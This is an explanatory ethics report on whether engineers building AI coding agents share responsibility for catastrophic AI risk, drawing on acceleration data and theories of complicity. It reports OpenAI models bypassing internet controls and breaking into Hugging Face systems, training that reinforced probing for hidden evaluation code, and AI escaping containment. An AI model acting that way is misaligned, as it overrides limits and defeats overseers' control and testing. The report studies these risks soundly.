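# The responsibility of engineers who build automated coding tools for the risks of advanced AI

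## What automated coding tools do and how they could affect AI risk

Automated coding tools are AI systems that write, test or change software. The simplest tools complete a line of code as a programmer types it. The most capable, known as coding agents, take a written request and carry out the whole task. Companies sell these tools, and volunteers give them away. The laboratories that train the most powerful AI models also use them to build their next models.

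Some of the engineers who build automated coding tools believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction, a permanent loss of human control, or harm of similar scale. Doing this work while holding that belief raises the professional ethics question of whether they share responsibility for the danger, given that many other people contribute to it and that someone else might do the same work if they stopped. Any answer depends on what the tools do and how, if at all, they make a catastrophe more or less likely.

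### From finishing lines to finishing tasks

*The massive change in how software is produced*, an explainer from the Australian research group Gradient Institute, compares the coding tools of a few years ago to predictive text. The tool guessed the rest of the line, and the programmer pressed the tab key to accept. Chat assistants followed, then tools that could edit many files at once, then agents. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released its agent Claude Code in February 2025. GitHub, the main platform for storing and sharing code, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released their own agents that May. Code editors such as Cursor offer much the same ability in the window where the programmer already works.

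A coding agent consists of a language model, which takes in text and produces text, and a scaffold, an ordinary program that runs the commands the model writes and feeds back the results. Suppose a user reports that the export button in an accounting program fails for customers with accented names. The model writes a command to search the code for "export", and the scaffold runs the search and returns a list of files. The model reads two of them, finds a function that handles only plain English letters, and writes a replacement. The scaffold saves the change and runs the project's tests, which are automatic checks that the software behaves as intended. One test fails. The model uses the error message to find the same problem in another file, fixes it, and adds a new test with an accented name. Once all the tests pass, the agent submits its changes as a pull request, a proposal for a human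 to review before the code goes into the program.

Much of a model's coding skill comes from reinforcement learning. Each training task consists of some software with something to build or repair and an automatic grader, often a set of tests hidden from the model. The model attempts the task many times, the grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Laboratories need large numbers of these tasks and buy some from outside suppliers.

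The tasks that agents can complete have grown longer very quickly. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 article by Anthropic, reports that this time rose from about four minutes for the company's Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to twelve hours for its Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. Real work, however, often lacks the clear description that test tasks tend to have. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers working on code they knew well were 19% slower with AI tools, although they believed they had been faster. Gradient Institute cautions that the trial predates the latest generation of agents and that its results may no longer apply.

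### Capability work, safety work and four engineers

Capability work makes AI systems able to do more, whatever its purpose. Safety work is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, for example by testing models for dangerous behaviour or by finding ways to make them act as their developers intend, which researchers call alignment. The same work can be both. For example, an engineer might teach a model to find security flaws so that people can repair them, which is meant to reduce harm but also makes the model more capable.

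Companies have begun to write rules that depend on the distinction between capabilities research and safety research. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Alignment, security and safety research are exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary by a programmer who uses coding agents daily, objects that the company itself decides which category a project belongs to. The objection has some force even if everyone at the company is honest, because much of the work fits both categories.

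The moral questions are easier to test with examples, so this report uses four invented engineers. Ruth is a researcher at a frontier laboratory, one of the few companies that train the most capable models, and she works on making its next model better at long programming tasks. Anton works for a supplier that builds training tasks and graders and sells them to several laboratories, including Ruth's. Leila is a product engineer at a company that makes a code editor. Her company trains no frontier models, but pays laboratories for the use of theirs and resells the service. She works on how the editor selects the right files and shows users what has changed. Owen maintains an open-source coding agent, a scaffold that anyone can download, alter and connect to whichever model they like. Ruth and Anton improve the model itself, while Leila and Owen improve the software around it. All four think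 an AI catastrophe is a real possibility.

### How faster coding could speed up AI research

Building an AI model largely involves writing and running software. Engineers write the code that prepares data and spreads a training run over thousands of chips. Researchers write experiments, run them and read the results. A tool that speeds up programming can therefore speed up AI development. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thinks skill at agentic coding matters more than skill at advanced mathematics for starting a feedback loop in AI development.

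In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes a feedback loop in AI development. A laboratory hands a large share of its coding and experiments to its model, so the next, more powerful model arrives sooner. That model does even more of the work, so its successor arrives sooner still. Each round leaves people less time to verify that a new model is safe before it starts helping to build the next one. The loop leads to recursive self-improvement (the "RSI" of the title), in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help.

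Automated coding tools could lead to a catastrophe through faults that nobody catches in time. Today's models occasionally behave in ways their developers did not intend. Anthropic describes a future in which this behavior becomes more frequent and less understood as models build their successors, until people lose control. It also describes a future in which models are aligned well enough to find safety solutions that humans have missed, and says that this is among the things it is least certain about.

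For automated coding tools to lead to a loss of human control over AI, four conditions must all hold. Faster coding has to speed up AI research, and that research has to keep producing gains after the easy ones are gone. Safety checks have to fall behind, and the faults they miss have to cause people to lose control rather than cause a less serious malfunction. There is now a fair amount of evidence on whether faster coding speeds up research, some on whether the gains continue, and little beyond argument on the other two conditions.

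### How much AI already contributes to AI research

Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is a cautious count because it includes only lines that reach production and that the company can trace to Claude. The tracing has gaps, and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic processes. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls that "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since it measures quantity and not quality. Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as a batch of over 800 fixes in April 2026 that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

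Anthropic also repeats one experiment with every model it releases. Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and is asked to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic asks readers to use these results only to compare models, because the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and real training runs have not become 52 times faster.

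There is a simple reason why large gains in one activity produce smaller gains overall. If a fraction p of a project's time goes to an activity, and a tool makes that activity s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a project that a tool doesn't speed up limit how much faster the whole project can go. If programming takes half of a research project and a tool makes it ten times as fast, the project finishes about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant programming would only double the pace. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck, and choosing which problems to work on remains largely a human task. The company tested its models on this kind of choice by asking them for a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path. A separate Claude judged that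 Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the human's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the human's move had been strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

Staff surveys give high estimates of the productivity benefit but are hard to trust. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent claimed about four times the output they would have had without AI. In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that a survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk. It cited the survey's sample size, the framing of its questions and programmers' known difficulty in giving calibrated estimates of their own speed.

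Researchers also disagree about what a true fourfold gain would imply. Anthropic has estimated that doubling overall progress in this way would take an uplift roughly ten times what it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls that very hard to believe and guesses that progress would double if researchers' labour were accelerated around fivefold. If that is right, a modest error in the surveys could be the difference between a mild effect on progress and a very large one.

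In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D (research and development) Automation Index, which rates how much of the company's AI research Claude performs. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, at AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was rated AL3 or above, and none was rated AL5.

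The rise is steep, but the index calls for care because Anthropic used Claude for both the research and the ratings. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels. Claude researched how people carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. A laboratory could hand over a quarter of its tasks to AI and speed up by far less than a quarter, or by more.

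METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is the closest thing to an outside check on speed. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that, since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had grown at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It saw no significant bottleneck likely to stop progress over the following year. By the time of the assessment,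 staff using the most capable internal model reported being about twelve times as productive. If Redwood's guess is roughly right, that should have far more than doubled the rate of progress, so either staff overestimate their productivity or labour contributes less to progress than Redwood supposes.

METR's twofold estimate is uncertain for several reasons. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on the judgement of one small team. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially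 sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster (reprinted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That fear is reasonable for someone who believes in the feedback loop.

Anthropic's own statements changed over the same months. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress in capabilities. The company's public risk report in August put the effect below that point. The private version was less certain, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just under two, and although Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from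 the July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document released with the model in September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Then, on 10 November, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the filing with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier. In the system card, Anthropic says it does not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it is somewhat uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing is based on what Anthropic expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

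The evidence makes it likely that coding tools now significantly speed up capability research at one leading laboratory, but it does not establish a self-sustaining feedback loop. Such a loop would require each gain in speed to produce further gains large enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next improvement. One year of faster progress at one company is too short a record to show whether this is happening.

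There is less evidence on whether safety checks keep pace. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform. An automatic monitor screened their actions, more than a billion decisions over the month, and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system picked out about 50 high-priority cases a week for humans to read. The low block rate alone doesn't show whether the agents behave well or the monitor misses actions it should block.

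### Revenue and cyber capability

Coding tools also help pay for AI development. A programmer pays for an editor or an agent, and the company that sells it pays an AI laboratory each time the tool calls the laboratory's model. The laboratory spends this income, and the investment it attracts, on more computing power to train more capable models. Coding is a large part of this business. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reported in 2025 that about 44% of traffic through Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, involved coding. Traffic is an imperfect measure of revenue, and the figure predates much of the growth in agents.

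If METR is right that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration, then extra revenue did not cause it by paying for more compute, although compute may still account for much of the progress that was already happening. Extra revenue also gives a company more to lose by being cautious, though this effect is harder to measure. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic warned investors in its October prospectus that safety measures could slow its gains relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

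Coding tools could also affect AI risk more directly, by improving models' cyber capabilities. To repair unfamiliar software, an agent has to read it, guess where it breaks, test the guess, and try again if the guess is wrong. An attacker follows the same steps, so a model that gets better at repairing software will usually get better at attacking it. People could use such a model to attack hospitals, power grids or the computers where AI laboratories store their models. An AI system could also use the skill itself to get past the barriers meant to contain it, which would remove one of the main protections against a loss of control.

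In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI models bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into parts of the company's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" and says that no human directed the dangerous actions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. The harm was limited, but the incident was a concrete example of a danger that many engineers had known mainly from arguments. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that in September an Anthropic employee resigned and publicly accused AI companies of gambling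 with people's lives.

### How the same tools could lower the risk

Automated coding tools can also run experiments for safety researchers. Anthropic published the best-documented case in April 2026. The experiment tested whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The goal was to close the gap between how well the weak supervisor did alone and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of roughly $18,000 in computing power. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that companies deploy.

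Agents do best where success is easy to score, as it usually is in capability research. Many of the hardest questions in safety, such as whether a model would behave differently if it believed nobody was watching, have no reliable score. So a tool that speeds up all measurable work may well help capabilities more than safety, even if nobody intends it. The balance also depends on what work a laboratory gives its agents. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that in a sample week in July 2026, safety work received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of what went to AI-driven research. Anthropic warns that these figures understate its effort on safety, because safety research can take a lot of people's time but need less computing power than training a frontier model.

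Even if automated coding tools sped up safety and capability research equally, they would leave less time before advanced AI arrives. Some protections need that time, and coding tools do little to speed them up. Regulators have to write rules, courts have to hear cases, and users have to live with a system long enough to learn how it fails. Defenders of building these tools can fairly reply that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for safety researchers to have strong tools before it arrives.

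Repairing software flaws is the more tangible benefit. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme for cyber defence, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in important software. Once a flaw is repaired, neither a criminal nor a runaway AI system can use it. But Anthropic says the bottleneck has already moved from finding vulnerabilities to patching them, and until they are patched, attackers with the same capability could find and exploit them. The tools also introduce new flaws. In 2025, the security company Veracode found vulnerabilities in about 45% of the AI-written code samples it tested. Gradient Institute, which cites the result, warns that Veracode sells products for this problem and that its test predates current agents.

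### Which routes run through which engineer

The routes do not pass through the four engineers equally.

| Engineer | Faster AI research | Revenue for computing power | Cyber capability | Faster safety research | Repair of flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, laboratory researcher | Direct: her laboratory uses the model to build the next one | Direct: better coding sells | Direct | Direct, if safety staff use the model | Direct |
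| Anton, training-task supplier | Direct, at several laboratories | Indirect: his tasks make models easier to sell | Direct, more so if his tasks involve security | Direct, through the models and the quality of his graders | Direct |
| Leila, product engineer | Weak, unless AI researchers use her editor | Direct: her company pays the laboratories | Weak | Weak | Moderate, through her customers |
| Owen, open-source maintainer | Moderate: any laboratory can adopt his agent | Indirect: his users pay for models | Moderate: he cannot choose his users | Moderate, especially outside the large laboratories | Moderate |

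These judgements are about the direction of the influence. Its size for any one person has to be calculated separately, and for most individuals it will be very small.

Ruth has the clearest connection to AI risk. Her work contributes to every route by which coding tools could affect that risk, including the helpful ones, and her laboratory can use it before the public sees it. Anton never works on a model directly, but his graders give him an influence over safety that Leila and Owen lack. A grader that a model can cheat will reward cheating. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face activity, and found that probing for hidden files and evaluation code had become more frequent and that training had reinforced it. A supplier who builds graders carefully makes models more capable and may also make them more honest, while careless work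 may improve only their capability.

Any effect Leila's editor has on AI risk comes almost entirely through money. Showing changes more clearly adds little to what a model could do in an attack or a research programme, and it may help users catch the model's mistakes. But if the editor also leads a million programmers to pay for more use of frontier models, the laboratories receive a share of those payments, and she has no say in whether they spend it on training runs or safety research. Owen takes no money for his scaffold, which a thief can use as easily as a university safety group can. He could add a confirmation step before the agent runs risky commands, and most users would probably keep it, but the few who didn't want it could delete it in a minute.

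## What it means for an engineer to be responsible

Ruth's work could affect AI risk by several routes, but whether she is responsible for that risk also depends on what "responsible" means. In the causal sense, an engineer is responsible for an outcome if her work helped bring it about. She is blameworthy if others can fairly criticise or resent her for it, and answerable if they can fairly ask her to explain and justify what she did. She may also have a duty to prevent or repair harm, and duties that come with her profession. People arguing about AI engineers often shift from one meaning to another, for example from "your work contributed" to "you are to blame".

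### Responsible in one sense and not in another

Suppose Owen tests a new version of his coding agent carefully and releases it, and a rare fault makes it delete a clinic's appointment records. His work caused the loss. If his tests were as thorough as anyone could reasonably expect, he isn't to blame, but he still ought to explain to the clinic what happened, repair the fault and warn other users. Leila had no part in this, but she would have had a duty to tell Owen if she had noticed the fault while trying out his agent.

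An engineer can also deserve blame when no harm follows. Suppose Ruth hides a test result showing that her model cheats, and a colleague finds it before the laboratory releases the model. Her colleagues would be right to blame her, even though she caused no damage.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that a person can have a duty to answer for a harm without being to blame for it. He uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener holds that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. The driver meets both conditions even if he drove perfectly. The child's parents can ask him what happened, and it would be callous of him to reply that it was bad luck and nothing to do with him. He can answer briefly that he took care and the accident was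 beyond his control. Other philosophers think he has nothing to answer for, because the accident doesn't reflect any judgement he made. Kiener accepts that his argument isn't conclusive, but he thinks a duty to answer best explains what the driver owes the family.

No AI catastrophe has happened, so no engineer deserves blame for causing one. For now, others can ask Ruth to justify her part in creating the risk and to do what she can to reduce it. They can also blame her if she works carelessly or dishonestly.

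### The problem of many hands

Thousands of people contribute to a frontier model, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for the harm it does. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where many officials contribute in different ways to the same decision. The usual responses are to hold either the person at the top or the whole organisation responsible. Thompson thought both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what part each person played in causing the outcome and whether they acted willingly.

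His complaint applies well to AI companies. If only the chief executive is responsible for a model, nobody is responsible for a bad grader the chief executive never heard of. Holding only the company responsible lets Ruth agree that it acted wrongly without changing anything about her own work.

*The Problem of Many Hands* (van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues, 2011) uses climate change as its example and defines the problem as a gap in the distribution of responsibility. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* quotes a stricter definition from a book by van de Poel and others: one can reasonably hold the group morally responsible for the outcome, but not any of its members. By that definition, an AI catastrophe would be a case of many hands only if every engineer, manager and official involved had a good excuse. This could happen if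 a thousand people each made a sensible decision with the information they had, but the combined result was disastrous.

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that philosophers are too quick to conclude that no individual is responsible in such cases. Kiener thinks AI creates an abundance of responsibility. When a self-driving vehicle kills someone, software engineers, testers, compliance officers, the designers of the alerts and the user may all have played a part. He thinks the practical problem is that so many people have to answer for the death.

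The Hugging Face break-in looks more like a case where many people were responsible than one where no one was. Some people set up the training that reinforced probing for hidden files, others ran the tests with reduced safeguards, and others missed the early signs. Each could explain part of what happened, though probably not all of it.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 AI experts, surveyed in late 2025, would divide responsibility for addressing AI risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which respondents answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds, the experts rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing each of 24 risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly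 all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies received 4 or 5 for most of them. Members of the public affected by AI received mostly 2s and 3s, although the experts thought them among the most vulnerable. One respondent wrote, "I cannot overstate how much more responsible the 'upstream' actors are".

These ratings are for organisations and groups, so a 5 for Ruth's laboratory doesn't mean that she would get the same rating. They are a poor measure of blame, because the researchers defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence. The categories also fit some engineers badly. Anton's employer supplies material for training models, so it might count as an infrastructure provider. That group received comparatively low ratings, even though a carelessly made grader can teach a model to cheat.

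The experts rated each group separately, so a high rating for governments did not lower the rating for developers. Ruth's laboratory is no less responsible if regulators fail to act.

### Two accounts of complicity

Complicity is responsibility for a wrong or harm because one contributed to, or took part in, what others did. Philosophers disagree about whether contributing is enough or a person has to take part. On either account, a charge of complicity in wrongdoing assumes that somebody is doing wrong, and an engineer who thinks her laboratory's work is justified will reject that assumption. To compare the two accounts, suppose that Ruth's laboratory is acting wrongly by making its models more capable faster than it can check them.

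In *Moral Accountability and Collective Action*, a chapter of his book *Complicity*, Kutz (2000) writes that many of the worst harms of modern life come from people acting together, and that one person rarely makes a difference to them. If people were responsible only for the effects they produce, no individual would be accountable for these harms, and since groups consist of individuals, nobody would be. Kutz avoids this result by holding people accountable for what they intentionally take part in. In the next chapter, *Complicitous Accountability*, he applies this idea to the firebombing of Dresden and holds every participating airman accountable in some form. What others may demand of each airman depends on his position and his relation to the victims. Accountability for participation adds to ordinary responsibility, so someone who directly causes a harm is accountable for that as well,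 as *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* points out in reply to a critical review.

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, reply that people can contribute to a project without joining it. A householder who gives a Boy Scout money for his troop's project has contributed to the project but has not joined the troop. For Lepora and Goodin, a person is complicit if her contribution is neither involuntary nor accidental, and if she knows, or could and should have known, that she is contributing and that the other person's act is wrong. She doesn't have to share the wrongdoer's purpose. Anyone who meets these conditions has "a case to answer", even if she has a perfectly good defence. People who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit. Lepora and Goodin's later summary, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), calls them co-principals, each fully responsible for the outcome.

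How much blame a complicit person deserves depends on several factors, which *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a guide to the book, combines in an equation:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is the person's responsibility for her own act, which depends on how voluntary it was and how much she knew. B is the badness of the wrong, C is the size of her contribution, and S is how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. C is larger if the contribution is essential, close to the harm or hard to reverse. A bank teller who opens a vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery, but R is zero, so he deserves no blame.

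The equation works better as a list of questions than as a calculation. Taken literally, it implies that sharing a shoplifter's purpose is as bad as sharing a murderer's, because B doesn't affect the second term. It also has no units, so we can't use it to work out whether the product of B and C is large or small for an AI catastrophe, where B is enormous and any one engineer's C is tiny.

The two accounts mostly agree about Ruth. She intends to help build her laboratory's next model, so she is a participant in Kutz's sense. Lepora and Goodin would probably call her a co-principal, since she helps carry out the project that is supposed to be wrong. The accounts would differ more if the laboratory threw away her last six months of work. Kutz could still hold her accountable for taking part, while Lepora and Goodin would find that she had contributed much less.

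The accounts disagree about Anton. If he sees himself as helping the laboratories to train better models, Kutz can treat him as a participant. If he sees himself as a supplier who delivers what customers order, Kutz would treat him as a facilitator, someone who aids a wrong without intending to promote it, and Kutz discusses facilitators separately. It seems odd that Anton's view of his job should matter so much when the graders are the same in both cases. For Lepora and Goodin, he is complicit either way, because he knows what the graders are for and supplies them regularly. His attitude affects only how far he shares the laboratories' purpose. *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing* (Lawson 2013) would extend Kutz's principle to people who take part knowingly, which would bring it closer to Lepora and Goodin's view.

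Leila resembles the householder who gives money to the Scout. She works on a code editor and takes no part in any laboratory's plans, so Kutz's central cases don't cover her. Lepora and Goodin can still find her complicit, because she knows her work brings the laboratories revenue. She therefore has to justify her work, but she probably deserves little blame because her contribution is small and far from any harm.

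Owen isn't part of any laboratory's project either, and he shares no purpose with a thief who downloads his agent. On the second account, what counts most against him is that he can't take his contribution back, because people who have copied the code will keep it even if he deletes his project's page. In his favour, he knows only that some user may do wrong, not who or how.

According to *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, a person can also be complicit because their professional role depends on their organisation's principles. This would separate Ruth sharply from Leila. Ruth's job exists because her laboratory has decided to build more capable models, whereas Leila's editor would still need engineers if every laboratory stopped building more capable models.

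For most work on coding tools, Lepora and Goodin's account is more useful than Kutz's, because much of the help that laboratories receive comes from outsiders who sell, pay or publish. Kutz's account is based on joint projects, so it applies less well to these outsiders. But it can explain why someone inside a very large project is accountable even when her own share of the effect is close to nothing.

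### The argument for responsibility, premise by premise

The argument that an engineer is responsible for harm further down the line has four premises:

1. Her work contributes to the harm, or to the chance of it.
2. She foresees harm of that kind, or would foresee it if she took reasonable care.
3. She could act differently at a cost that others can fairly ask her to bear.
4. She has no adequate excuse, such as coercion or blameless ignorance.

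If all four hold, she bears some responsibility for the harm if it happens, and until then she must answer for adding to the risk. This doesn't settle how much responsibility she bears or whether her work is justified. Someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was wrong but denies being to blame, whereas someone who offers a justification denies that the act was wrong.

The first premise is easiest to establish for Ruth and Anton, whose work changes the models themselves. Whether it holds for Leila depends mainly on what laboratories do with the money, and for Owen it depends mainly on who uses his agent.

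All four engineers think that an AI catastrophe is a real possibility, but that isn't enough to establish the second premise, because foreseeing that something might happen is different from knowing that it will. Lepora and Goodin discuss someone who gives a match to Sam, knowing that Sam will use it to do wrong. An engineer is usually more like a shopkeeper who sells matches to a whole town and knows that one of the buyers may start a fire. The shopkeeper isn't complicit in every arson, but he would be at fault if he sold matches to small children or ignored a warning about a particular customer. So the engineers' foresight supports a duty to take care more strongly than it supports a charge of complicity.

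The third premise depends on what an engineer controls. *Responsibility beyond Control*, by van de Poel and Sand, describes a paradox in which people use technology to control their surroundings and, in doing so, create risks that they can hardly control. Ruth can't decide when her laboratory releases a model, let alone what other laboratories do. But she does control whether she tests her own work, reports a problem or accepts a project, and the premise requires no more than that.

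Some engineers would lose much more than others by acting differently. The guide to Lepora and Goodin's book counts an engineer as complicit if she helps to build an oppressive system under threat of dismissal, although such pressure can reduce her blame. The threat of losing a well-paid job when other companies are hiring is much weaker pressure than being held at gunpoint. The pressure is stronger if her right to live in a country depends on the job, and a fair critic would take that into account.

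### Do later choices break the chain?

After an engineer's work is done, many other people make decisions that affect whether a catastrophe follows. Executives release the model, customers choose how to use it, and governments decide whether to regulate it. According to one objection, the engineer is not responsible for what results from these people's free choices.

The match example shows why this can't be true in general. Sam chooses freely to use the match, but someone who helped him knowing what he would do can't use Sam's freedom as a defence. Lepora and Goodin write that Sam's wrongful intentions "bleed into" those of the person who helps him. The objection is stronger where the later choice was hard to foresee, or where the person who made it knew more and had the authority to decide. If Ruth reports a dangerous fault and her chief executive releases the model anyway, most of the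 blame belongs to the chief executive. But Ruth's defence is weaker if she expected the release and kept improving the model.

Another problem with the objection is that it applies equally to benefits. If other people's free choices mean that Ruth isn't responsible for the harms of her model, then she also can't take credit for a medicine that chemists discover with it, since the chemists chose to look for it. Engineers who defend their work by pointing to its benefits therefore can't also rely on this objection.

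If humans lose control of an AI system, the cause may be a fault that developers and testers missed, with no later wrongdoer involved. Those who trained and checked the system would then be the nearest people in the chain of causes who could have acted differently.

### Is a general-purpose tool neutral?

A related objection is that a coding tool is neutral, like a hammer, and that only its users make it good or bad. The same agent can indeed repair a hospital's software or break into it. In *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers*, Dent (2018) accepts that developers can do little about a person determined to misuse their technology, but he asks them to consider how someone acting in good faith might go wrong and whether they can add protections.

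Dent's example is a fatal crash in 2016 involving a Tesla in computer-assisted mode, which the driver was using in conditions Tesla had not designed it for. One US agency found no safety defect, which suggested that the driver was responsible. A second agency concluded that the automatic controls had played a major role, because the car let him use them where they were unsafe. The second finding is a good reason to doubt that tools are neutral, since designers decide what a tool makes easy and what it prevents.

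The objection that tools are neutral is most plausible for Leila's work on showing users what has changed in their code. Owen's agent is less neutral, because he chooses its default settings, including whether it asks for confirmation before running a risky command. The objection is least plausible for Ruth and Anton, because they help to decide which behaviour training rewards, and the purpose of a grader is to favour some behaviour over the rest.

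A general-purpose tool also has predictable effects when enough people use it. Leila can't know what any one customer will do, but her company can estimate how much its customers will spend on frontier models. Owen can be confident that at least one of his many users will try to attack something.

### Sincere belief and culpable ignorance

Many engineers would give a simpler defence, which is that they sincerely believe their work does good. In an online discussion of AI company staff, a participant who works on capabilities at Anthropic objected to calling such people "evil". The employee believed that this work made a catastrophe less likely overall, but put the chance that it was a terrible mistake at about 25%. The employee also thought that most laboratory staff don't believe their work does the harm that critics attribute to it, so taking the job usually doesn't violate their principles.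 But the employee granted that critics could reasonably accuse staff at major laboratories of something like negligence or wilful ignorance, and that this can be a serious moral failing.

A critic replied that ignorance doesn't remove responsibility. The critic argued that someone who works hard to elect an apparently principled politician bears some responsibility for cleaning up if that politician turns out to be disastrous. The campaigner does have a duty to help repair the damage, but she isn't to blame if she had every reason to trust the politician. Distinguishing this duty from blame resolves much of the dispute.

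The rest of the exchange concerns what the staff could have known. Another critic argued that most AI workers have heard the arguments about danger, and that their chief executives have acknowledged the risks. The employee agreed that failing to take such arguments seriously is a stain on a person's character, but thought that most people would fail in the same way. The first critic answered that most people don't fail this way, because they don't work at AI laboratories. This is a good answer, since passengers can demand that a pilot follow the checklist even though skipping one is a common human weakness.

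The employee also conceded that someone who shared the critics' beliefs and still took a typical laboratory job would show a worse failure of character than a tobacco worker. That matters for Ruth, Anton, Leila and Owen, who can't plead ignorance of the danger. They can be excused only by a belief about their own work, such as that it does more good than harm, and only if they took reasonable care in forming it. Ruth has particular reason to be careful, because her salary depends on which answer she reaches. She might also avoid the question by thinking of each project as a technical puzzle. Kutz discusses participants who, in this way, fail or refuse to see how their actions add to a collective harm.

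In a related discussion, another critic argued that Anthropic's employees have a duty to check whether their company is working towards something very bad, though not to spend all their energy on this. The critic said that people who are likely to have a significant effect on the danger should mostly remove it, avoid the situation or at least make the risk very clear to others, and that they should speak out if the company's leaders oppose regulation. A participant who disagreed thought it sensible to accept some risk of being drawn into a harmful organisation, and said that people in AI safety often hold strong but arbitrary views which company leaders have sometimes been right to resist. That is a reason for employees not to defer to every critic, but it doesn't excuse them from finding out what their employer is doing.

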